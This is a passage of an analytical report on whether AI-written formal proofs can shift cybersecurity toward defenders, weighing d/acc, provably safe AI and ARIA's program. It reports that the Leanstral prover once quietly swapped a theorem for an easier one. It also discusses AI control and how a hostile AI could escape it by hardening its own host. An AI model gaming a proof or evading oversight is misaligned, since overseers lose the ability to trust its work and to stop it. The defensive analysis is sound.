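Defenders have had clearer success with browsers, which accounted for less than 10 percent of such flaws in 2025, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that efforts to harden browsers are working, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some of the decline may not be real.

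Attackers who did target browsers bypassed the strengthened sandbox. They used to escape it by exploiting general weaknesses in the sandbox itself, but every escape that Google analyzed from 2025 exploited the operating system or hardware-specific software underneath, such as the code that controls a phone's graphics chip. A proof about the sandbox alone would probably also displace attacks to other software on the same device.

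The evidence for a wider move, from consumer products to business software, is weaker than it first appears. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), business products had 37 percent of the flaws in 2023. Google's later figures are 46 percent for 2024 and 48 percent for 2025, a record. Converting these percentages into numbers of flaws gives a different picture:

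| Year | Business products | Consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 36 | about 62 |
| 2024 | 36 | 42 |
| 2025 | 43 | 47 |

Between 2023 and 2024, business products' share of exploited flaws rose only because attackers exploited fewer flaws in consumer products. If attackers had simply moved from consumer to business products, the number of flaws exploited in business products should have risen by as much as the number in consumer products fell. In 2025, attackers exploited more flaws in both.

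Attackers also differ in what they target. Companies that sell spyware to governments concentrate on phones and browsers, whereas Chinese espionage groups favor network equipment, which often can't run software that detects intruders. A spyware company whose customers want to read someone's messages can't substitute a flaw in a corporate firewall, but a criminal gang looking for any company to extort can switch far more freely. The fraction *r* is therefore likely to be higher for criminals after money than for spies after a particular person.

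Deception may be another example. Email phishing started 22 percent of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6 percent in 2025, while voice phishing rose to become the second most common starting point. A live caller can adapt to the victim, and automatic email filters don't help against phone calls. But Mandiant redefined its categories in 2025 to separate email and voice phishing, so some of the change may come from the new labels.

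These records show that easier routes stay open for a long time, though none of them gives a value for *r*. Verizon found that organizations' outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in their cloud accounts. An attacker blocked by a proof would often have that long to try to get in through one of these weaknesses instead.

### Waiting for the safe version

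A proof protects only people who run the software version it covers. For existing software, that version usually reaches users as an update, so records of how quickly people install security patches suggest roughly how soon a proof would begin to help.

Patches now tend to arrive too late. Mandiant reports that in 2018, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. By 2024 the average was −1 day, and in 2025 it was about −7, meaning that exploitation began, on average, about a week before the patch came out. The average covers only exploited flaws, and a few early attacks can pull it down. Still, when attacks begin before a patch exists, a defender gains much more from software that never had the flaw than from faster patching.

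When a patch does exist, organizations are slow to finish installing it. The US cybersecurity agency keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Much of Verizon's patching data came from the security company Qualys. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that Qualys counts each affected machine separately, so one flaw on a thousand computers counts as a thousand instances. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalog, 35 percent of instances were still open, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent stayed open with no fix expected.

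The median time defenders took to close an instance after detecting it stayed at nine days, while the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that organizations need more automation, though Qualys sells tools that automate this work. The figures also support verification, because a flaw that never ships creates no instances to close.

The formula needs another factor for this delay. If *u* is the fraction of systems running the proved version, the share of breaches prevented is

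*s* × *c* × *u* × (1 − *r*).

If people adopted a version free of memory errors as quickly as they patch flaws that attackers are already using, *u* would be 65 percent after four weeks, and the 11 percent would shrink to 7. If half of the blocked attackers then returned by another route, it would shrink to 3.5 percent. Real adoption would probably be slower, because an update that only adds a proof doesn't fix a known, urgent problem. The organizations that wait longest are also likely to suffer more than their share of break-ins.

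Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year. They think this neglect may be rational, because skilled attackers have been scarcer than vulnerable companies, so a small firm with little worth stealing could expect to be left alone. Companies tend to increase their security spending only after an attack.

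Firms that rely on not being worth attacking are less safe when AI reduces the attacker's labor. If breaking into a firm costs $5,000 and yields $3,000, the attacker loses money. If the cost falls to $500, the same attack is profitable, even though the firm's systems haven't changed.

The easiest way to get verified software to such firms is through their suppliers. Murphy and Stone note that some of the security spending by leading companies benefits the customers who use their devices and hosted services. A cloud provider that adopts a verified library can protect thousands of businesses that don't know about it. Verizon found that outside suppliers played a part in 48 percent of breaches, so their software is a sensible place to start. The old, custom-built systems that many firms run themselves would remain exposed.

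### Following the money in cryptocurrency

Most companies never publish what an intrusion cost them. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to study because the transfers are visible on public ledgers. Some of these thefts exploited faulty code and others relied on stolen keys or deceived staff, the two kinds of case that matter here.

In the largest theft, on October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describe the exchange's account of the theft.

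1. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
2. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
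3. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, working from one developer's computer with the other's credentials, they ran a script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and kept taking others for nearly four hours.

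By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to repay its customers.

A proof that the signing service accepts only valid credentials would not have prevented this attack, because the attackers had valid credentials. The published accounts don't explain what the AI tool did, so a software flaw may have contributed at that step.

Other theorems could have limited the loss. One is that no more than a fixed amount can leave in any hour, whoever asks. With a limit of $50 million, four hours of theft would have cost about $200 million. A rule requiring two developers to approve each transfer would have been less useful, because these attackers controlled two developers' systems. Another useful theorem is that no funds can leave once staff have ordered a stop. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this didn't halt every transfer, and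 it had to devise new procedures to cancel the permissions the thieves had obtained. An exchange would have to choose these rules before anyone could prove that its software enforces them, and a strict hourly limit would also delay large withdrawals by honest customers.

The earlier thefts from KelpDAO and Balancer were much smaller. KelpDAO lost $292 million through a compromised signer, and Balancer lost more than $120 million through a rounding error in its code. The coding error accounts for one of the three thefts but less than 2 percent of the money lost. Three prominent cases are not a representative sample, and Binance alone determines the result, but they illustrate why counting incidents can give a very different value of *s* from adding up losses. Thefts through faulty contracts are common, as the 405 exploited contracts in SCONE-Bench show, and a proof could prevent many of them.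 But an exchange that holds billions of dollars behind a few people's credentials gives thieves a reason to spend five months deceiving those people.

### Why proofs hardly register in the data

Little verified software is in use, so even a large benefit would not show up in these totals. If one in a thousand break-ins through software flaws were aimed at a verified program, and proofs stopped all of those, total breaches would fall by 0.03 percent. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose by 11 percentage points in a single year for other reasons.

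The records also miss many attacks. Mandiant's percentages cover only organizations that called it in, and only investigations where it could work out how the intruder entered. Espionage groups remained undetected for a median of 122 days, and some victims presumably never find out. Charrier and colleagues think their own count misses some flaws in network equipment because so little of that equipment can record evidence of an attack. If so, the true *s* is higher than reported.

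Better data would need to show which programs have proofs. Google could measure the effect of Rust because it knew which language each part of Android was written in. Researchers could similarly track the 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and Theorem worked on, and compare the vulnerabilities reported in them over the next few years with those in similar unverified libraries. They would also need to record whether each flaw was in code that the proof covered and whether the affected users had installed the proved version. Comparing break-ins would take much longer, because Google counted only 90 flaws across all software that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was available.

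## Defensive accelerationism and provably safe AI as strategies

Proofs barely appear in the records so far, so a strategy built on them is a bet on how attackers and defenders will behave later. Supporters of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, see formal verification as one of many defensive technologies to develop faster. Advocates of provably safe AI go further and want proofs to constrain AI systems that nobody has reason to trust.

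### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared the general enthusiasm for technology but worried about a few dangers, above all superintelligent AI, and wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up.

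His review of the idea a year later, *d/acc* (2025), covers defenses against diseases, physical threats, cyberattacks and misinformation. He favors those that don't give more power to a central authority. He thinks free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy, and expects that when it is hard, people will fight until the strongest party rules.

Buterin also rejects the alternatives because speeding up every technology could leave attackers with the advantage, a central authority in charge of defense can itself become the danger, and slowing technology down gives the lead to whoever cheats.

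He wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge." d/acc therefore rests on the demanding premise that a technology helps defenders more than attackers even when everyone has it. A finished proof fits this premise well because an attacker can't use it to break the program it covers. The AI that writes the proof is a harder case because it may also write exploits.

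The strategy also needs provers that many people can run. If only a few companies had them, everyone else's security would depend on those companies. Buterin has tried Leanstral, a model with downloadable weights that specializes in Lean, on a laptop, where it wrote about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, the 100 million tokens assumed earlier for one library proof would take 77 days, if the model could complete the proof at all. A small organization could wait that long for one important component, but not for hundreds.

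### A small core that is proved end to end

Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, an essay on formal verification from May, describes how software could become much safer even if most of it stays full of bugs:

1. Developers divide software into a small core, which everything else depends on, and a much larger edge.
2. Each part of the edge runs in a sandbox with only the permissions its task requires, so a bug there does limited damage.
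3. Developers keep the core small, and spend the extra work that AI can do on making it secure.
4. For each part of the core, people state what it must do, either as a short theorem or as a simple program that is easy to read. AI writes a fast version, perhaps directly in machine instructions, and proves that it meets the theorem or matches the simple program.
5. The proofs join up end to end, so a mismatch between two parts of the core would make them fail.
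6. A user's computer checks the proof once and then runs the fast version.

Buterin proposes operating-system kernels, Ethereum and systems for connected devices as such cores. He hopes they will also include the hardware for computing that doesn't need top speed.

The plan works best when a goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it. For example, Ethereum's programs use 256-bit numbers, but a typical RISC-V processor adds only 64 bits at a time. The evm-asm project adds two 256-bit numbers with 30 machine instructions, most of which move data or carry a digit from one 64-bit piece to the next. The goal, that the result must equal (*a* + *b*) mod 2²⁵⁶, fits on one line.

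Another of Buterin's examples is a STARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. The software is very complicated, but its main security property is simple. If the software accepts the claim that program *P* turns input *x* into output *y*, then either *P*(*x*) = *y* or someone has broken the hash function it relies on.

The goal for Ethereum's whole virtual machine, which runs every program on the network, is less simple. The plan is to prove that the fast version matches a readable one written in Lean. Buterin concedes that ten versions could be provably equivalent and still share a flaw that lets a thief empty other people's accounts, but he thinks this is much less likely than such a flaw in one of today's versions.

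The strongest evidence for the design is the HACMS quadcopter, which kept flying while attackers who controlled its Linux partition destroyed the camera application. But an aircraft can fly without its camera, whereas many programs at the edge handle what an attacker wants. An email program has to read email, so someone who hijacks it can read the email however good the sandbox is. The secure-core plan therefore needs a second premise, that attackers can't get what they want by controlling the edge. That premise failed in the October 2026 theft from Binance, because the thieves used a wallet developer's valid credentials. A verified core would have executed their commands unless one of its rules limited what a valid user could do.

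Someone also has to decide what is worth proving. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* compares the cost of a proof with the cost of living with the uncertainty, and concludes that for most software a proof is not worth it. Nethermind sells machine-checked proofs, so it has no obvious reason to understate their value. Its conclusion supports verifying a small core rather than trying to verify everything.

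### Buterin's own list of limits

Buterin devotes much of the May essay to ways in which a proof can mislead:

- People forget to prove the properties that matter most.
- The statement to be proved may be no simpler than the code.
- The proof may rest on an assumption that turns out to be false.
- Developers may verify one part of a system and then suffer a serious flaw in another part, including the hardware.
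- Lean itself may have bugs.
- An AI may quietly replace the statement with an easier one, as Leanstral once did when Buterin used it.
- No proof can compare a program with what people actually want, because nobody can write human intentions down in full.

One of his historical examples is an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could read messages without the key could also factor the key's public number *N*. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that the proof also gives attackers a method. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Suppose *N* is 55, the toy key used earlier. An attacker squares 2 to get 4 and tricks the owner into decrypting it. Modulo 55, the number 4 has four square roots, 2, 13, 42 and 53, and the owner may well answer 13. The difference between 13 and 2 is 11, which is a factor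 of 55, so the attacker now has the key. The theorem was correct, but it didn't cover an attacker who could get chosen messages decrypted.

Buterin's remedy is to state one's intentions in several ways and have a computer check that they agree. Programmers already do this with tests and data types. With formal verification, they could ask ten friends to list the properties a program should have, then try to prove them all. If a property fails, either it or the program is wrong. This should catch many careless specifications, but it does little about a property that none of the ten thinks of, such as the rule about trades that was missing at Balancer.

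Buterin's optimism rests only partly on proofs. He expects the danger from AI that finds bugs to be temporary, and credits memory-safe languages, sandboxes and better testing with much of the progress so far. He sees AI-assisted proof as speeding up this existing trend. His claim is more modest than ARIA's, and it would still hold if proofs turn out to cover less than their advocates hope.

### Proofs against a hostile AI

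If a theorem proves that a program does nothing forbidden on any input, it holds no matter who sends the input. It applies to a superintelligent AI as much as to a teenager with a laptop, as long as the attack stays within the proof's model of the system. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro build on this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that because no AI, however capable, can do what is mathematically impossible, proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling.

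Tegmark and Omohundro propose that computers run only code that comes with a proof that it obeys rules set by people. An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof. Hardware would enforce the rules and detect tampering. The same method would secure systems an AI might try to seize, such as power grids or laboratory machines, so that they reject forbidden commands from people or AIs. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify.

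*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), co-authored by Tegmark and Omohundro, gives a more general framework. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

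Suppose an AI fills a water tank 100 centimeters deep. The world model might be that the level rises by at most 2 centimeters a minute and that the valve takes at most two minutes to close. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If a small verified program starts closing the valve whenever the level reaches 95 centimeters, the water can rise by at most another 4 centimeters, to 99. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals, because the AI can't override the program.

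Both proposals need more than proofs that are easy to produce. The safety rules being proved must cover every way an AI could do serious harm, including by acting through people. Either everyone able to build a dangerous AI must put it behind such controls, or the rest of the world must be hard enough to attack that it doesn't matter if some don't.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program initially targeted the first of these conditions. According to ARIA's May 2026 updated thesis, the program set out to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper," a system that checks its proposed actions against a specification.

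ARIA changed its plan for two reasons. First, AI improved faster than ARIA had expected, so it canceled an £18 million effort to train specialized models and put the money into tools for modeling and proof. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the program's leadership said that general-purpose models would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway. Second, ARIA came to think that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. A related reason, according to the program's page, is that ARIA had wrongly assumed that companies might not openly release high-risk AI with both harmful and beneficial uses.

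The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As of December 2026, it has £59 million in total, of which £22 million goes to eight projects that use AI to verify real software and hardware. Their targets range from systems containing AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the program is due to end in late 2027.

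The change matters because ARIA's plan no longer depends on worldwide cooperation. Gatekeepers protect the world only if nearly all powerful AI runs behind them, whereas verified software protects its users even when the attacker's AI has no restrictions, so a single country can act on that plan.

This approach still relies on some assumptions about AI. ARIA lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can reject a false proof from a hostile model, but it can't make the model do the work or detect when the model helps people write a subtly weak specification.

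### Giving defenders a head start

Other programs try to help defenders before proofs are common. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, with up to $100 million in free use. The premise is that defenders who search first can find most of the flaws that attackers would later find with the same model. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, searching first could reduce the risk to zero.

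The head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That is enough time for a strong team to find and fix flaws in its own product, but hardly enough for maintainers of other software to fix thousands of flaws and for users to install the updates. In Anthropic's later count, most of the flaws still had no confirmed patch.

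Early access also fits poorly with d/acc, because the company that owns the model decides who counts as a defender. Free proofs for open-source software avoid this problem, since anyone can use them. Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 libraries is the largest example so far. A public funder could still do much more, because the test harnesses use only a small part of a typical library.

Governments have put much more money into finding and blocking attacks than into proof. A British plan of October 24, 2026 gives £70 million to a center for detecting vulnerabilities and £60 million to a National Cyber Shield, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. Together they are about six times what ARIA is spending on its eight projects. In the United States, DARPA started the TRACTOR program in 2024 to translate old C code into Rust automatically.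 Android's experience suggests that this could remove most memory errors, though it falls short of a fully verified rewrite.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* compares adopting verified software to the repairs that thousands of teams made before the year 2000, when old programs were expected to misread the date. The comparison helps convey the scale of the work, but it is misleading about organizations' motives. Every organization knew the deadline for those repairs and would have suffered if it hadn't made them. A company that postpones verified software has no such deadline and may never be attacked.

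### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that advocates of provably safe AI promise guarantees that mathematics can't give. Proofs are about symbols, but the real world is too complicated to model exactly, and people can rarely measure its starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson adds that AI is unlikely to overcome these problems until it is already powerful enough to be dangerous.

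The water tank illustrates his point, because the proof assumes that the valve closes within two minutes, and a real valve can rust. Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that a guarantee may be a probability. If the valve sticks once in 10,000 closings and closes once a day, the chance of an overflow within a year is at most about 3.6 percent. With a second valve that fails independently at the same rate, the chance is about 1 in 270,000. ARIA similarly plans for controllers with a monitor and a backup.

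This answer works well for valves, which engineers can test thousands of times, but poorly for harms that nobody can model or measure. A laboratory could prove that a DNA-making machine refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers, but proving that it never makes anything harmful would require a model of how any new sequence behaves in a human body. Clever attackers make this problem worse because they look for conditions under which a measured failure rate no longer applies. For example, two valves may fail independently when the cause is rust, but not when an attacker jams both.

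Dickson's objection therefore greatly weakens the hope of certifying everything an AI might do in the world. It applies much less to the secure core, because a program's instructions are already symbols. Hardware can still depart from its model, as Spectre showed, but engineers design chips to behave like their models, and nobody designed cells or crowds that way.

### What if there isn't enough time?

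Buterin thought the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, which would not leave enough time to build all these defenses. In their view, someone would have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up the good kind.

Buterin's reply in *d/acc* concedes a good deal. He proposes making people legally liable for harm that AI causes, and suggests including the owners of equipment that an AI hacks. That would give the neglected companies in Verizon's data a reason to adopt verified software. If stronger measures proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures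 would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt a favored company or army.

He regards both measures as stopgaps, since a computation that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. With short timelines, d/acc is therefore a plan to gain time and make use of it.

Fast AI progress also speeds up defense, but only the part of the work that AI does, not the slow replacement of old systems. ARIA expected general-purpose models to improve so quickly that it dropped its own model training. Such progress could make proofs easy to produce sooner and still lengthen the period in which attacks outpace adoption.

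### Who benefits from hardened systems?

Provers also have offensive uses, most immediately because a failed proof attempt points to a bug. d/acc's supporters can answer this best for new software, since attackers never see the version with the bug if developers finish the proof before publishing the code. For software already in use, attackers can run the same prover on the same code, so defenders have to find and fix bugs first. Funders who accept this argument should pay for bug fixes and their installation along with the proof.

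A harder problem is that verified software protects whoever runs it. The company or state with the strongest AI could verify its own systems, keep its best model private and attack everyone else's unverified systems. A hostile AI could also verify the software on the computers it runs on, and people would then be unable to stop it by hacking them. They would need some other means, such as cutting the power or withholding the signatures in Buterin's scheme.

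Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal raises a similar issue, since hardware that runs only approved code gives great power to whoever writes the rules. ARIA funds research on how the people affected by a specification could have a say in it, and treats the question as unsolved.

Buterin proposes spreading defensive tools widely, which reduces the leader's advantage without removing it. Suppose the leader can break into 90 percent of other organizations and none of them can break into it. If freely available proofs lower that share to 40 percent, the leader is as safe as before but can do far less harm. If only the leader's partners get the proofs, the gap between insiders and everyone else grows, so hardening is much safer when it is available to everyone.

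### If defenders gain only in the long run

A gain against ordinary crime is worth having even if it comes late. Attackers will use AI whether or not defenders invest in proofs, so the cost of the strategy is whatever else the money could have bought. ARIA values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, which assumes nearly perfect proofs, universal adoption and no displacement. More cautious assumptions still give a large saving. ARIA cites an estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020. If 35 percent of that cost comes from attacks on code, and proofs removed the 35 percent of code flaws that are memory errors, 65 percent of systems adopted the proofs, and half of the blocked attackers found another way in, the saving would be about £200 billion a year. Estimates of the total cost are very rough, but a thousandth of that saving would be nine times the budget of ARIA's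 eight projects.

For someone worried mainly about catastrophe, an eventual advantage for defenders isn't enough, because an irreversible disaster could happen first. Suppose, using invented odds, that each year there is a 3 percent chance of such a disaster, and that verified systems would prevent it. The chance that the disaster comes before those systems is 26 percent if they take ten years to arrive and 9 percent if they take three.

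This affects the strategies differently. Project Glasswing is useful only in the short run, so it complements proofs without depending on when they arrive. Builders of the secure core can protect one system at a time, starting where a break-in would be hardest to reverse. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan can't partially succeed in this way against an AI that can already escape control, because the proofs have to be in place before that AI exists. A defensive advantage that arrives later would be too late for their plan unless there is a way to delay such systems.
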